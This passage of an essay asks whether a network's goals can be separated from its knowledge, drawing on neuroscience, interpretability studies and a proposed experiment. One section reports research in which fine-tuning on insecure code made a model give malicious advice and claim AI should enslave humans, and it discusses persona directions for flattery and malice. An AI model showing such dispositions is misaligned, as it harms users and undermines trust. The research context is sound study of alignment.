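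The mouse smells one fruit on a companion's breath (C) and then finds another (S). We could represent these two variables with one unit whose activity is C − S, or with the three neurons described earlier, whose rates are C, S and 1 − S·C.

| Breath (C) | Fruit (S) | One unit in superposition | Three neurons, one with nonlinear mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0, 1, 1 |
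| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

In an example of superposition that Shi and colleagues work through, the single unit stores two variables, C and S, in one dimension. A positive value means only C is 1, and a negative value means only S is. The code fails when both are 1, because their effects cancel and the unit's activity is the same as when both are 0. If each variable is 1 in only 1% of cases, independently of the other, this happens once in 10,000 cases. For the mouse, each variable is 1 half the time, so the code would fail in a quarter of cases. Reading either variable this way would then be no more accurate than always guessing its average.

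The three neurons do the opposite, spreading two variables over three dimensions. This lets a linear decoder detect a mismatch. It can't do that with the single unit, because the two mismatch values, −1 and 1, lie on either side of the match value, 0. But the three neurons have no superposition, because C and S each have their own axis, and so does their product, if we count it as a third feature.

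So superposition doesn't imply nonlinear mixing, since the single unit's activity is just a weighted sum, and nonlinear mixing doesn't imply superposition. A network can have both, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which studied small artificial networks, expected superposition to occur in real ones too, but was much less certain that the geometry it had found would carry over. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

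Some researchers think the brain uses superposition too. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, propose a single framework for biological and artificial networks. In one demonstration, they add an image network's responses to a picture of an elephant and a picture of a pink ball, and the sum closely resembles its response to a picture of both. This doesn't show that features share dimensions, because responses can also add up this way when every feature has its own direction at right angles to the others. In related work that also analysed biological data, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues report evidence that superposition may underlie representations in the brain.

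The two kinds of mixing would create different problems for someone looking for a goal. Suppose a goal and two other features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart. Pushing activity one unit along the goal's direction would lower the reading along each of the other two by half a unit, so editing the goal would have side effects. With nonlinear mixing, the goal's effect on activity might depend on the situation, so a direction found for the goal in one kind of prompt might not work in another.

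There is also reason to doubt that a lasting goal would be in superposition. In the single-unit example, sharing the unit between two variables gives less error than storing one and treating the other as 0 only if each is active less than half the time. A network might represent "this text is about Portuguese tax law" in a shared direction because the feature is rarely active. A goal that affected nearly every output would interfere with other features nearly all the time. Training might therefore give it a direction of its own, or build it into the weights so that no activation varies with it.

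### Energy and training

Real neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and every spike uses energy. In *The computational role of structure in neural activity and connectivity*, Ostojic and Fusi (2023) mention theoretical work suggesting that these two constraints together favour codes in which different neurons represent different variables.

Suppose two neurons each follow a different binary variable, firing at a rate of 0 or 1. Over the four possible conditions, their rates add up to 4. If we mix the variables by rotating the code 45 degrees, one neuron's rate would have to fall to −0.71 in one condition. Firing rates can't be negative, so we must add a baseline of 0.71 to that neuron in every condition, which brings the total to about 5.7. The distances between the responses to the four conditions are unchanged, but the code requires 41% more firing.

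Unlike firing rates, the values in a transformer's residual stream can be negative, and standard training doesn't penalise large ones for using energy. The residual stream's axes also have no special status, unlike individual neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that without special axes, we should expect units to respond to several features even if there is no superposition. Mixed units in a residual stream are therefore unsurprising, whereas mixed neurons in cortex have a disadvantage that some benefit, such as flexibility, presumably outweighs. Feedforward layers are a closer match to cortex because they apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately.

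These differences are mainly in hardware. They affect how a code lines up with individual units, but rotating a code doesn't change whether a goal has its own subspace. Training can have a deeper effect because it can change how the points are arranged relative to each other.

*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) showed this with networks that had one hidden layer. The networks were trained to classify images of blobs by horizontal position in one context and by vertical position in another. Flesch and colleagues varied the size of the random initial weights. When these weights were large, the connections into the hidden layer changed little, and the networks learned mainly by adjusting how they read out an almost random mixture of the inputs. When the weights were small, the hidden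 layer learned a code suited to the task.

Flesch and colleagues call the code from large starting weights "lazy" and the code from small ones "rich". The lazy code needed nine directions to account for 95% of the variance, while the rich code needed six. In the rich code, each context mostly suppressed the position that didn't matter, and the positions that did matter lay along perpendicular directions. Lazy networks learned up to ten times faster, but rich networks were more robust to noise.

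Flesch and colleagues then trained 32 people to decide whether to plant trees based on their leafiness in one context and their branch density in the other. Brain scans fitted the rich code best in three regions, including the dorsolateral (upper outer) prefrontal cortex. But each point in a scan combines the activity of many neurons, so the scans can't show how mixed the selectivity of individual neurons was. They also reanalysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys doing a similar task. One monkey's activity supported the perpendicular arrangement, while the other's mostly reflected a single feature of the stimulus.

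This is a serious problem for the fourth premise. The networks had the same architecture, task and learning rule, but learned different codes because their initial weights differed in size. Even if a transformer had the same architecture as cortex, we couldn't infer how separable its goals were without knowing how it had been trained. The experiment concerned tasks rather than goals, but there is no obvious reason why goals would be less sensitive to training.

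### Tasks set by the prompt

The rule code that Wallis and colleagues found in monkeys tracked a rule that could change from one trial to the next. To find something similar in a language model, we should probably look at how the model represents the task in its current prompt. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) supports this comparison by noting that prefrontal cortex is important for working memory, attention and control, which people use when they learn a new task from a few examples.

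The examples in the prompt "hot: cold, big: small, tall:" imply that the task is to give opposites, and a capable model will continue with "short". Hendel and colleagues (2023) found that language models can represent a task like this in a compact form, a "task vector", that affects their outputs. Todd and colleagues (2024) traced such representations to a small number of attention heads in the middle layers. According to *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025), averaging these heads' activity can produce a single "function vector" for the task, which works in much the same way as a task vector. When researchers add this vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, such as "fast:", the model still tends to carry out the task.

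Later work has extended the idea and shown some of its limits. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* applies it to models that process images as well as text. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that a task vector is a weighted sum of the examples in the prompt, but says the mechanism is still poorly understood. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) tests whether such a vector lets a model interpret negated sentences it hasn't seen, a harder task than giving opposites.

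*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) extracted function vectors from different tokens in a prompt. The effective ones tended to come only from the colons, where the model has to produce an answer. This suggests that the model forms a transferable representation of the task when it needs one, rather than holding it constantly the way the monkey's neurons held the match rule during the delay. The team found this in the Qwen3 family of models, but could not get function vectors to trigger a task without examples in the Gemma 3 family.

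If function vectors are the right counterpart of a prefrontal rule code, a model's representation of its current task can be quite separable, at least for simple tasks. The causal evidence is also stronger than in the monkeys, because researchers have inserted the vector and seen behaviour change. But a function vector for giving opposites is useless once the prompt asks for a translation, so function vectors reveal little about goals in the alignment sense, which persist when the instructions change.

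A disposition trained into the weights is a better candidate for a lasting goal. Suppose a model refuses to help build a weapon, whether the request comes as a translation exercise, a coding problem or a short story. The function vectors for these tasks would presumably differ, while whatever produces the refusal would have to work in all three. To find it, researchers would need to vary the disposition independently of the task, for example by giving the same prompts to versions of a model that were trained differently.

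### Gates that transformers learn

Despite these differences, cortex and transformers have a good deal in common. Ohmae and Ohmae (2026), in *Brain-AI convergence*, argue that both learn models of the world by predicting what comes next and correcting their errors. They cite evidence that activity in human cortex during language comprehension is more similar to activity in AI systems trained to predict the next word than to activity in other language systems. König and Negrello go further and match the parts of a transformer to the layers of cortex. They propose that feedback from other cortical areas, which carries information about the current task and the brain's predictions, plays the role of queries. They present this as a hypothesis to test and don't claim that cortex literally runs a transformer's equations.

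More direct evidence comes from experiments on working memory. In one influential theory, clusters of prefrontal neurons act as separate addresses for information, and circuits through the basal ganglia and thalamus act as gates. An input gate controls whether new information enters an address, and an output gate controls which address affects the next response. In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations*, Traylor, Merullo and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer without built-in gates would learn something similar.

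Tiny transformers, with two layers and no feedforward parts, were trained to track two registers that each held one symbol. At every step, the network received an instruction to store or ignore, the name of a register, and a symbol. It had to report whether the symbol matched the one in that register. If the instruction was "store", the new symbol then replaced the old one.

In a network that solved the task perfectly, keys acted as input gates and queries as output gates. Symbols marked "store" received 86.8% of the second layer's attention, while those marked "ignore" received 0.4%. When Traylor and colleagues gave a stored symbol the key it would have had under "ignore", attention shifted away from it every time. When they changed the query to refer to the other register, attention moved to that register's symbol.

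Training didn't always produce gating. Of 20 further networks that differed only in their random starting weights, five were perfectly accurate and the rest scored between 94% and 99.99%. Many of the less accurate ones failed the tests for gating, so they had probably found some other strategy. An extended study with the same title (Soni, Traylor and colleagues, 2026) found that whether networks learn gating also depends on the task. When each register had its own set of symbols, the networks could succeed without binding symbols to registers, and they didn't develop the full gating mechanism. Networks that did learn it coped better with unfamiliar inputs and could keep track of more items.

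This is good evidence that similar demands can lead cortex and transformers to similar solutions. It also bears on subgoaling, which Miller and Cohen left unexplained, because Traylor and colleagues' networks did something like it when they replaced the symbol in one register and kept the symbol in the other. But the registers held arbitrary symbols that the experimenters supplied, so the networks learned to preserve information without anything we would naturally call a strategy.

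Gating also works differently in the brain and in transformers. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that ordinary attention has no separable equivalent of the basal ganglia's gate, and that transformers resemble the hippocampus more than the whole system for controlling working memory. This is compatible with Traylor and colleagues' results, because keys and queries can act as gates without being a separate component.

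For goals, the way the gates learn probably matters more. *Cognitive Control*, an article on working memory, explains that the circuits in which dopamine reinforces movements extend into prefrontal cortex, where they act as gates for working memory. Soni and Frank (2025) modeled these circuits in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*, using reinforcement learning to adjust the gates. If this account is right, what an animal keeps in mind depends partly on what has brought it reward, and keeps changing as the animal gets new rewards. Traylor and colleagues' transformers learned their gates from the correct answers to a memory task and had no drives that could change them afterwards. The transformers resemble the brain in how they manage information, but the experiments give us no reason to think they acquire or hold goals in a similar way.

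## Can networks with mixed units still have separable functions?

Comparing artificial networks with cortex is an indirect way to learn how the networks hold goals. A more direct way is to look for separable functions by removing part of a network's activity and measuring what it can still do. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) used this method to look for double dissociations in networks whose units respond to several tasks.

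### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues distinguish three ways two functions might be separable. In unit-level modularity, the functions depend on different units. In orthogonal modularity, they may share every unit, but their subspaces are at right angles, so rotating the code would give each function its own axes. In linear modularity, the subspaces can meet at other angles, and separating them also requires stretching or shearing the code.

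Suppose two functions share two units. Function A moves activity along the first unit's axis, and function B moves it along the diagonal between the two axes. If their signals have strengths a and b, the units' activities are

x = a + 0.71b and y = 0.71b.

Rotating the code keeps the 45-degree angle between the two functions' directions, so no rotation can give each function its own axis. But we can still recover both signals, since a = x − y and b = y/0.71. We can then set b to zero and convert back to unit activities, which leaves A's signal intact.

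The full test works like this:

1. Saha and colleagues fit a transformation that converts the network's activity into three blocks of coordinates. One block has to contain enough information for task A and another enough for task B. The third holds everything else.
2. They run the network on new trials. At every time step they convert its activity, set A's block to zero and convert back.
3. They measure how much accuracy falls on each task, then repeat the procedure with B's block.
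4. They take the smaller of the two intended drops and subtract the larger of the two unintended ones. A negative result counts as zero.

If removing A's block cut accuracy by 60 percentage points on task A and 10 on task B, and removing B's block cut it by 5 on task A and 50 on task B, the score would be 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. A perfect double dissociation would score close to 1.

They applied the test to recurrent networks with 256 units, each trained on 11 tasks. One task was to respond in the direction opposite a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Some networks had softplus units, whose output is never negative, and others had tanh units, whose output lies between −1 and 1. About 74% of the softplus units specialised in one of these two tasks, compared with 30% of the tanh units.

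| How the test divides the activity | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| By unit | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, removing the units most associated with one task damaged the other so much that the score was zero. Someone who looked only at units would have wrongly concluded that the two tasks were inseparable, so this network is a counterexample to the inference from mixed units to inseparable functions. But the separation was only partial, since a score of 0.47 is well short of 1.

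A flexible enough transformation might create a separation that wasn't there. Saha and colleagues tested for this in ten other tanh networks, which judged either the colour or the motion of a display depending on a cue. The fitted maps scored 0.261 on average. Random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts scored 0.0009, and maps fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.010. The separation therefore depended on how the networks had organised the two judgements.

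Rotations failed almost completely in these networks, so the colour and motion subspaces were not at right angles. With a linear map, removing the motion subspace cut accuracy on motion by about 39 percentage points, roughly to chance, and accuracy on colour by less than 4 points.

The same networks also show that a direction can predict a variable without being essential to the network's performance. A single direction accounted for 77% of the variance in motion strength, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The network needed a subspace of about 15 dimensions. Removing a single direction that predicted a model's goal might likewise have almost no effect.

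### Functions that share parts

Some pairs of tasks stayed inseparable under every transformation Saha and colleagues tried. The best score for the pair that involved comparing two stimuli immediately and comparing them across a delay was 0.052 in softplus networks and 0.000 in tanh networks. Scores were no better for a pair that required the same comparison with and without a cue indicating which stimuli to ignore.

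This is what we should expect if a network uses the same mechanisms for both tasks. Comparing stimuli across a delay requires everything that an immediate comparison requires, plus memory. Damage to memory could therefore impair only the delayed task, but any damage that impaired the immediate task would also impair the delayed one. The failure to find a double dissociation is good evidence that some functions overlap, and it also shows that the test can be too strict when one function is part of another.

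Pursuing a goal may be related to knowledge in the same way. The landmine campaigner can't work effectively for a treaty without knowing how treaties work, though a person can know how treaties work without wanting this one. If we measured only whether she succeeded, we might not be able to tell whether she had lost her knowledge or her goal. She could forget most of what she knew about treaties and still want the ban, so a fair test has to measure what a system is trying to achieve as well as whether it succeeds.

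A goal also can't be fully separated from knowledge of the things it concerns. In another control, Saha and colleagues tried and failed to separate an image's exact content from the category of the digit it showed, because the exact content determines the digit. Similarly, the goal of banning landmines includes the concept of a landmine, so no subspace could contain the full goal while excluding all knowledge of landmines.

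Saha and colleagues also studied larger networks, but used retrieval tests there instead of removing activity. For images, they looked for one subspace for content and another for artistic style. They took a picture, found its nearest neighbours in each subspace, and checked whether those neighbours showed the same scene or had the same style. In one vision model, neighbours in the style subspace matched the picture's style about 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. Dividing the model's activity by unit instead of by subspace gave almost no separation.

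Saha and colleagues did the same with meaning and grammar in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, using paraphrases and sentences with the same structure but different words. The subspaces again retrieved mostly the right kind of match. This is evidence that the models represent meaning and grammar in partly separate ways. It doesn't show that either function would survive the loss of the other, because they did not remove the meaning subspace and check whether a model could still write grammatical sentences. They describe such a behavioural test as a natural next step.

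Their results show that networks with mixed units can still have separable functions. But none of the pairs they separated consists of a goal and a world model, so the results don't show whether goals are separable too.

### Predicting success without wanting it

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for something closer to motivation. They trained a probe to predict from a language model's residual stream whether the model would answer a question correctly. When they discarded the coordinates the probe weighted least, its predictions hardly got worse, even with less than 1% of the coordinates left. They call the remaining coordinates value neurons, by analogy with brain cells that carry the value of an outcome.

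The probe's predictions were only moderately good before the model began its answer. Given one question the model went on to answer correctly and one it got wrong, the probe ranked them in the right order about 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of questions. Guessing would give 50%, and ranking questions by their length gave 62%. By the end of an answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 80%.

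Changing these coordinates had a much larger effect. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% to zero in one layer at a time of a model with 7 billion parameters. Averaged over four layers, its accuracy on maths problems fell from 75.2% to 20.3%. Removing the same number of random coordinates left it at 74.6%. When they removed value neurons from one layer, accuracy on simpler maths problems fell from 93.0% to 52.8%, but it rose by 3.6 percentage points on one test of factual recall and fell by 3.0 on another.

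Xu and colleagues call the evidence from these interventions preliminary. A probe trained on different answers from the same model might select different coordinates. Some of the selected coordinates also have unusually large values, which alone might explain why removing them does more damage. Zeroing several known kinds of influential weights and coordinates did much less damage, which counts against this explanation without ruling it out. The team also did not test models with more than 32 billion parameters, or tasks without a clear measure of success.

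Damage that isn't specific to reasoning could also explain the difference between maths and factual recall. Suppose the damage gives the model a 4% chance of going wrong at each step. The model would then complete a one-step answer without such an error 96% of the time, but a 20-step solution only about 44% of the time (0.96²⁰).

Even if the value neurons carry an estimate of success, that is not a desire for success. Some of these neurons seem to be present before a model has received any rewards. Xu and colleagues selected the top 1% of neurons in a model before and after reinforcement learning, and the two selections shared roughly 40% of their neurons, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Predicting text might itself require an estimate of success, since a solution that is going badly tends to continue differently from one that is going well.

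In one application, they identified a second set of coordinates, called dopamine neurons, that track changes in the expected outcome, much as a reward prediction error does. They then had models write four versions of each paragraph of a solution, and a separate program chose the version that the dopamine probe scored highest. Average accuracy over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when the program chose at random. The preference for success was in the program, since the same signals would presumably have led to more wrong answers if it had chosen the lowest score each time.

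To find a desire, researchers would need to show that the estimate guides the model's own choices. They could artificially raise the estimated value of one option and see whether the model switched to it in many situations. Xu and colleagues suggest steering the coordinates in future work but haven't done this experiment. Their removal experiment is also ambiguous, because a model could score badly after losing either its ability to do maths or whatever makes it try.

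### Are the neurons mixed at all?

In 2026, several researchers questioned whether units in language models are as mixed as most people had assumed. The dispute concerns units in the feedforward layers, usually called neurons, not the residual-stream coordinates that Xu and colleagues studied. In October, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable.

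Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one 32-billion-parameter model have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He had previously helped to popularise the opposite view. In 2023, a project he started classed only about 1.7% of the neurons in an earlier model as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

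Cammarata now thinks researchers often mistook a neuron's growth for arbitrary mixing. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the string "iy". Someone who saw only the final result might think the neuron had two unrelated jobs. But Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on how we treat weak activations and what we count as one job.

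In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) tested part of this in another model. They removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise report that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the directions that sparse autoencoders learn.

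Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. This work, from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, describes a neuron that fires for two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

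The "John" neuron is mixed if we classify it by the subject of the text, but not if we classify it by the word it promotes. Kaufman and colleagues had warned of the same problem in cortex.

The evidence from larger models is mixed. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, ran the same text through separately trained language models and looked for pairs of neurons that were each other's closest match. These shared neurons were more selective in larger models. Their number also grew, but more slowly than the total number of neurons, roughly as that total raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons would have about ten times as many shared ones, so their share of the total would fall to about a fifth of what it was. The other neurons, a growing majority, remained less selective.

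*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) raises a similar point in reply to Cammarata. It measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold. Explaining one prediction would therefore mean considering many more neurons in the larger model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to models with unpublished designs.

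If Cammarata is right, the argument from the brain is weaker, because units in language models resemble mixed neurons in cortex less than they seemed to. But neurons with clear functions wouldn't guarantee a separable goal. Shone and Dunlap report that changing a model's answer to a factual question usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of them represent something related to the fact. A goal might likewise depend on thousands of neurons, each with a clear function but also involved in other things. Such a goal could be easy to read but hard to change without side effects.

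The way neurons combine features may also differ from one network to another. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, trained pairs of small networks that were identical except for their random starting weights. Even when both networks represented the same features, they usually combined them differently in individual neurons. So a group of neurons that carried a goal in one model might have no obvious counterpart in another model with the same goal.

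### Changes that spread

Training a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour elsewhere, which is evidence that dispositions are tangled with other things. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the users had not asked for and the answers didn't mention. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, the trained model then gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no such answers.

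If the model's habit of writing safe code had been separable from its other behaviour, training should have been able to change that habit alone. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that at least some habits are connected to broader dispositions. It also shows how hard it could be to change one goal without changing others, since the people training the model might not think to check the other behaviour that had changed.

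But a control experiment suggests that the shared element was not knowledge of how to write bad code. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model still learned to write it but did not become broadly misaligned. These examples did not imply an intention to harm the user. One explanation is that the original training strengthened something like a malicious character, which then affected other conversations.

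Several experiments support the idea that such characters correspond to directions. *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find directions for traits such as flattery, malice and a tendency to make things up. The team collected a model's answers under instructions that encouraged flattery and instructions that discouraged it, then subtracted the average activity in the second group from the average in the first. Adding this vector to the model's activity made it flatter people more. When the team trained models on other data, changes in a trait correlated with shifts along its direction.

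A direction found in one model can also influence behaviour in another. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) took a direction from a model that had become broadly misaligned. Removing it from the activity of other versions of the model, made misaligned by training on different data, greatly reduced their misbehaviour too. This suggests that different kinds of narrow training changed something many tasks have in common, rather than creating many unrelated habits.

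*Persona Vectors* also reports evidence of entanglement. Pushing a model away from an unwanted trait as it answered could lower its score on a general knowledge test. Training on flawed answers in areas such as maths could also strengthen seemingly unrelated traits. A trait's direction can therefore be easy to find and still overlap with directions that serve other purposes.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared individual neurons in narrowly fine-tuned models, including some with emergent misalignment, with the same neurons before fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in earlier training. If a new disposition is made largely from existing parts, those parts probably still serve their old functions, and removing them could damage those functions as well as the new disposition.

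These results are strong evidence that a disposition can affect many tasks at once, so narrow training can have broad effects. They are weaker evidence that a disposition is inseparable from the model's knowledge, because a single separable disposition shared by many tasks would also have broad effects. The loss of general knowledge under steering does support inseparability, but it might only mean that the steering direction was imprecise or the steering too strong.

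A trait also isn't quite a goal. Flattery affects how a model behaves in many situations, but the model needn't be trying to bring about any outcome. Malice is closer to a goal, although a model might play a malicious character without pursuing any particular aim across conversations.

### How to separate a goal from knowledge

A better experiment would vary a model's goal and its knowledge independently. Suppose a language model manages a simulated island with two bays. Researchers train some versions to protect the island's otters and others to increase its herring catch, across many kinds of work, such as planning repairs, writing budgets and answering letters. They also teach each version one of two maps, with otters in the north bay and herring in the south, or the other way round. This gives four versions of the model, one for each combination of goal and map.

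After a storm, the model has to decide which bay to repair first. A version that wants to protect otters and believes they live in the north should choose the north. If we change its goal to herring, it should choose the south. But it should also choose the south if we leave its goal alone and change its map. This is the XOR problem again, and the choice of bay can't tell us which change we have made. Researchers would need to test the model's knowledge and its priorities separately:

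| What the researchers change | Bay it repairs first | Where it places the otters on a map | What it spends spare money on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | North | North | Otters |
| Its goal | South | North | Herring |
| Its knowledge | South | South | Otters |
| Both | North | South | Herring |

To make these changes inside a model, the researchers could look for one subspace that distinguishes the goals under both maps and another that distinguishes the maps under both goals. They would find the subspaces using half the tasks. On the other half, they would replace the activity in one subspace with activity from a different version of the model and check whether the model's behaviour matched the corresponding row of the table.

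The goal might instead be built into the weights, without any activity that varies with it. The researchers could then compare two versions with the same map but different goals, subtracting the otter version's weights from the herring version's. Adding this difference to an otter version with the other map should produce a model that pursues herring and still uses its own map. If the goal and the knowledge were not separable, the model would more likely pursue the wrong thing or make mistakes about where the animals live.

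The experiment would need a goal learned in training, because setting the goal in the prompt might reveal only a function vector for the current task. The researchers would also need to make equally large changes along random directions for comparison, and to test general abilities and traits such as honesty, because changing the goal might affect unrelated behavior, as training on insecure code did.

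Changing the model's knowledge may be hard. Shone and Dunlap report that most of the methods they tested for making models forget hazardous knowledge appeared to hide it rather than remove it. A model might therefore stop answering that the otters live in the north but still plan its repairs as if they did. Replacing one map with another would help, because researchers could check the model's answers and plans for signs of the old map.

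If the results matched the whole table, they would be a double dissociation between a goal and knowledge, showing that networks can hold goals separately even if every unit is mixed. If changing the goal always disturbed the map as well, across many training runs and methods of intervention, that would be much better evidence of entanglement than the selectivity of single units. Researchers might also find that they can change the map without affecting the goal but can't change the goal without affecting the map.

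Even a clear result would apply most directly to goals that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The training would pair every goal with every map, which might lead the model to represent them separately. A goal that arose by accident, alongside the knowledge needed to pursue it, could be harder to separate from that knowledge. Researchers could test this by training other models in which each goal appeared with only one map, then trying to change the goal alone.
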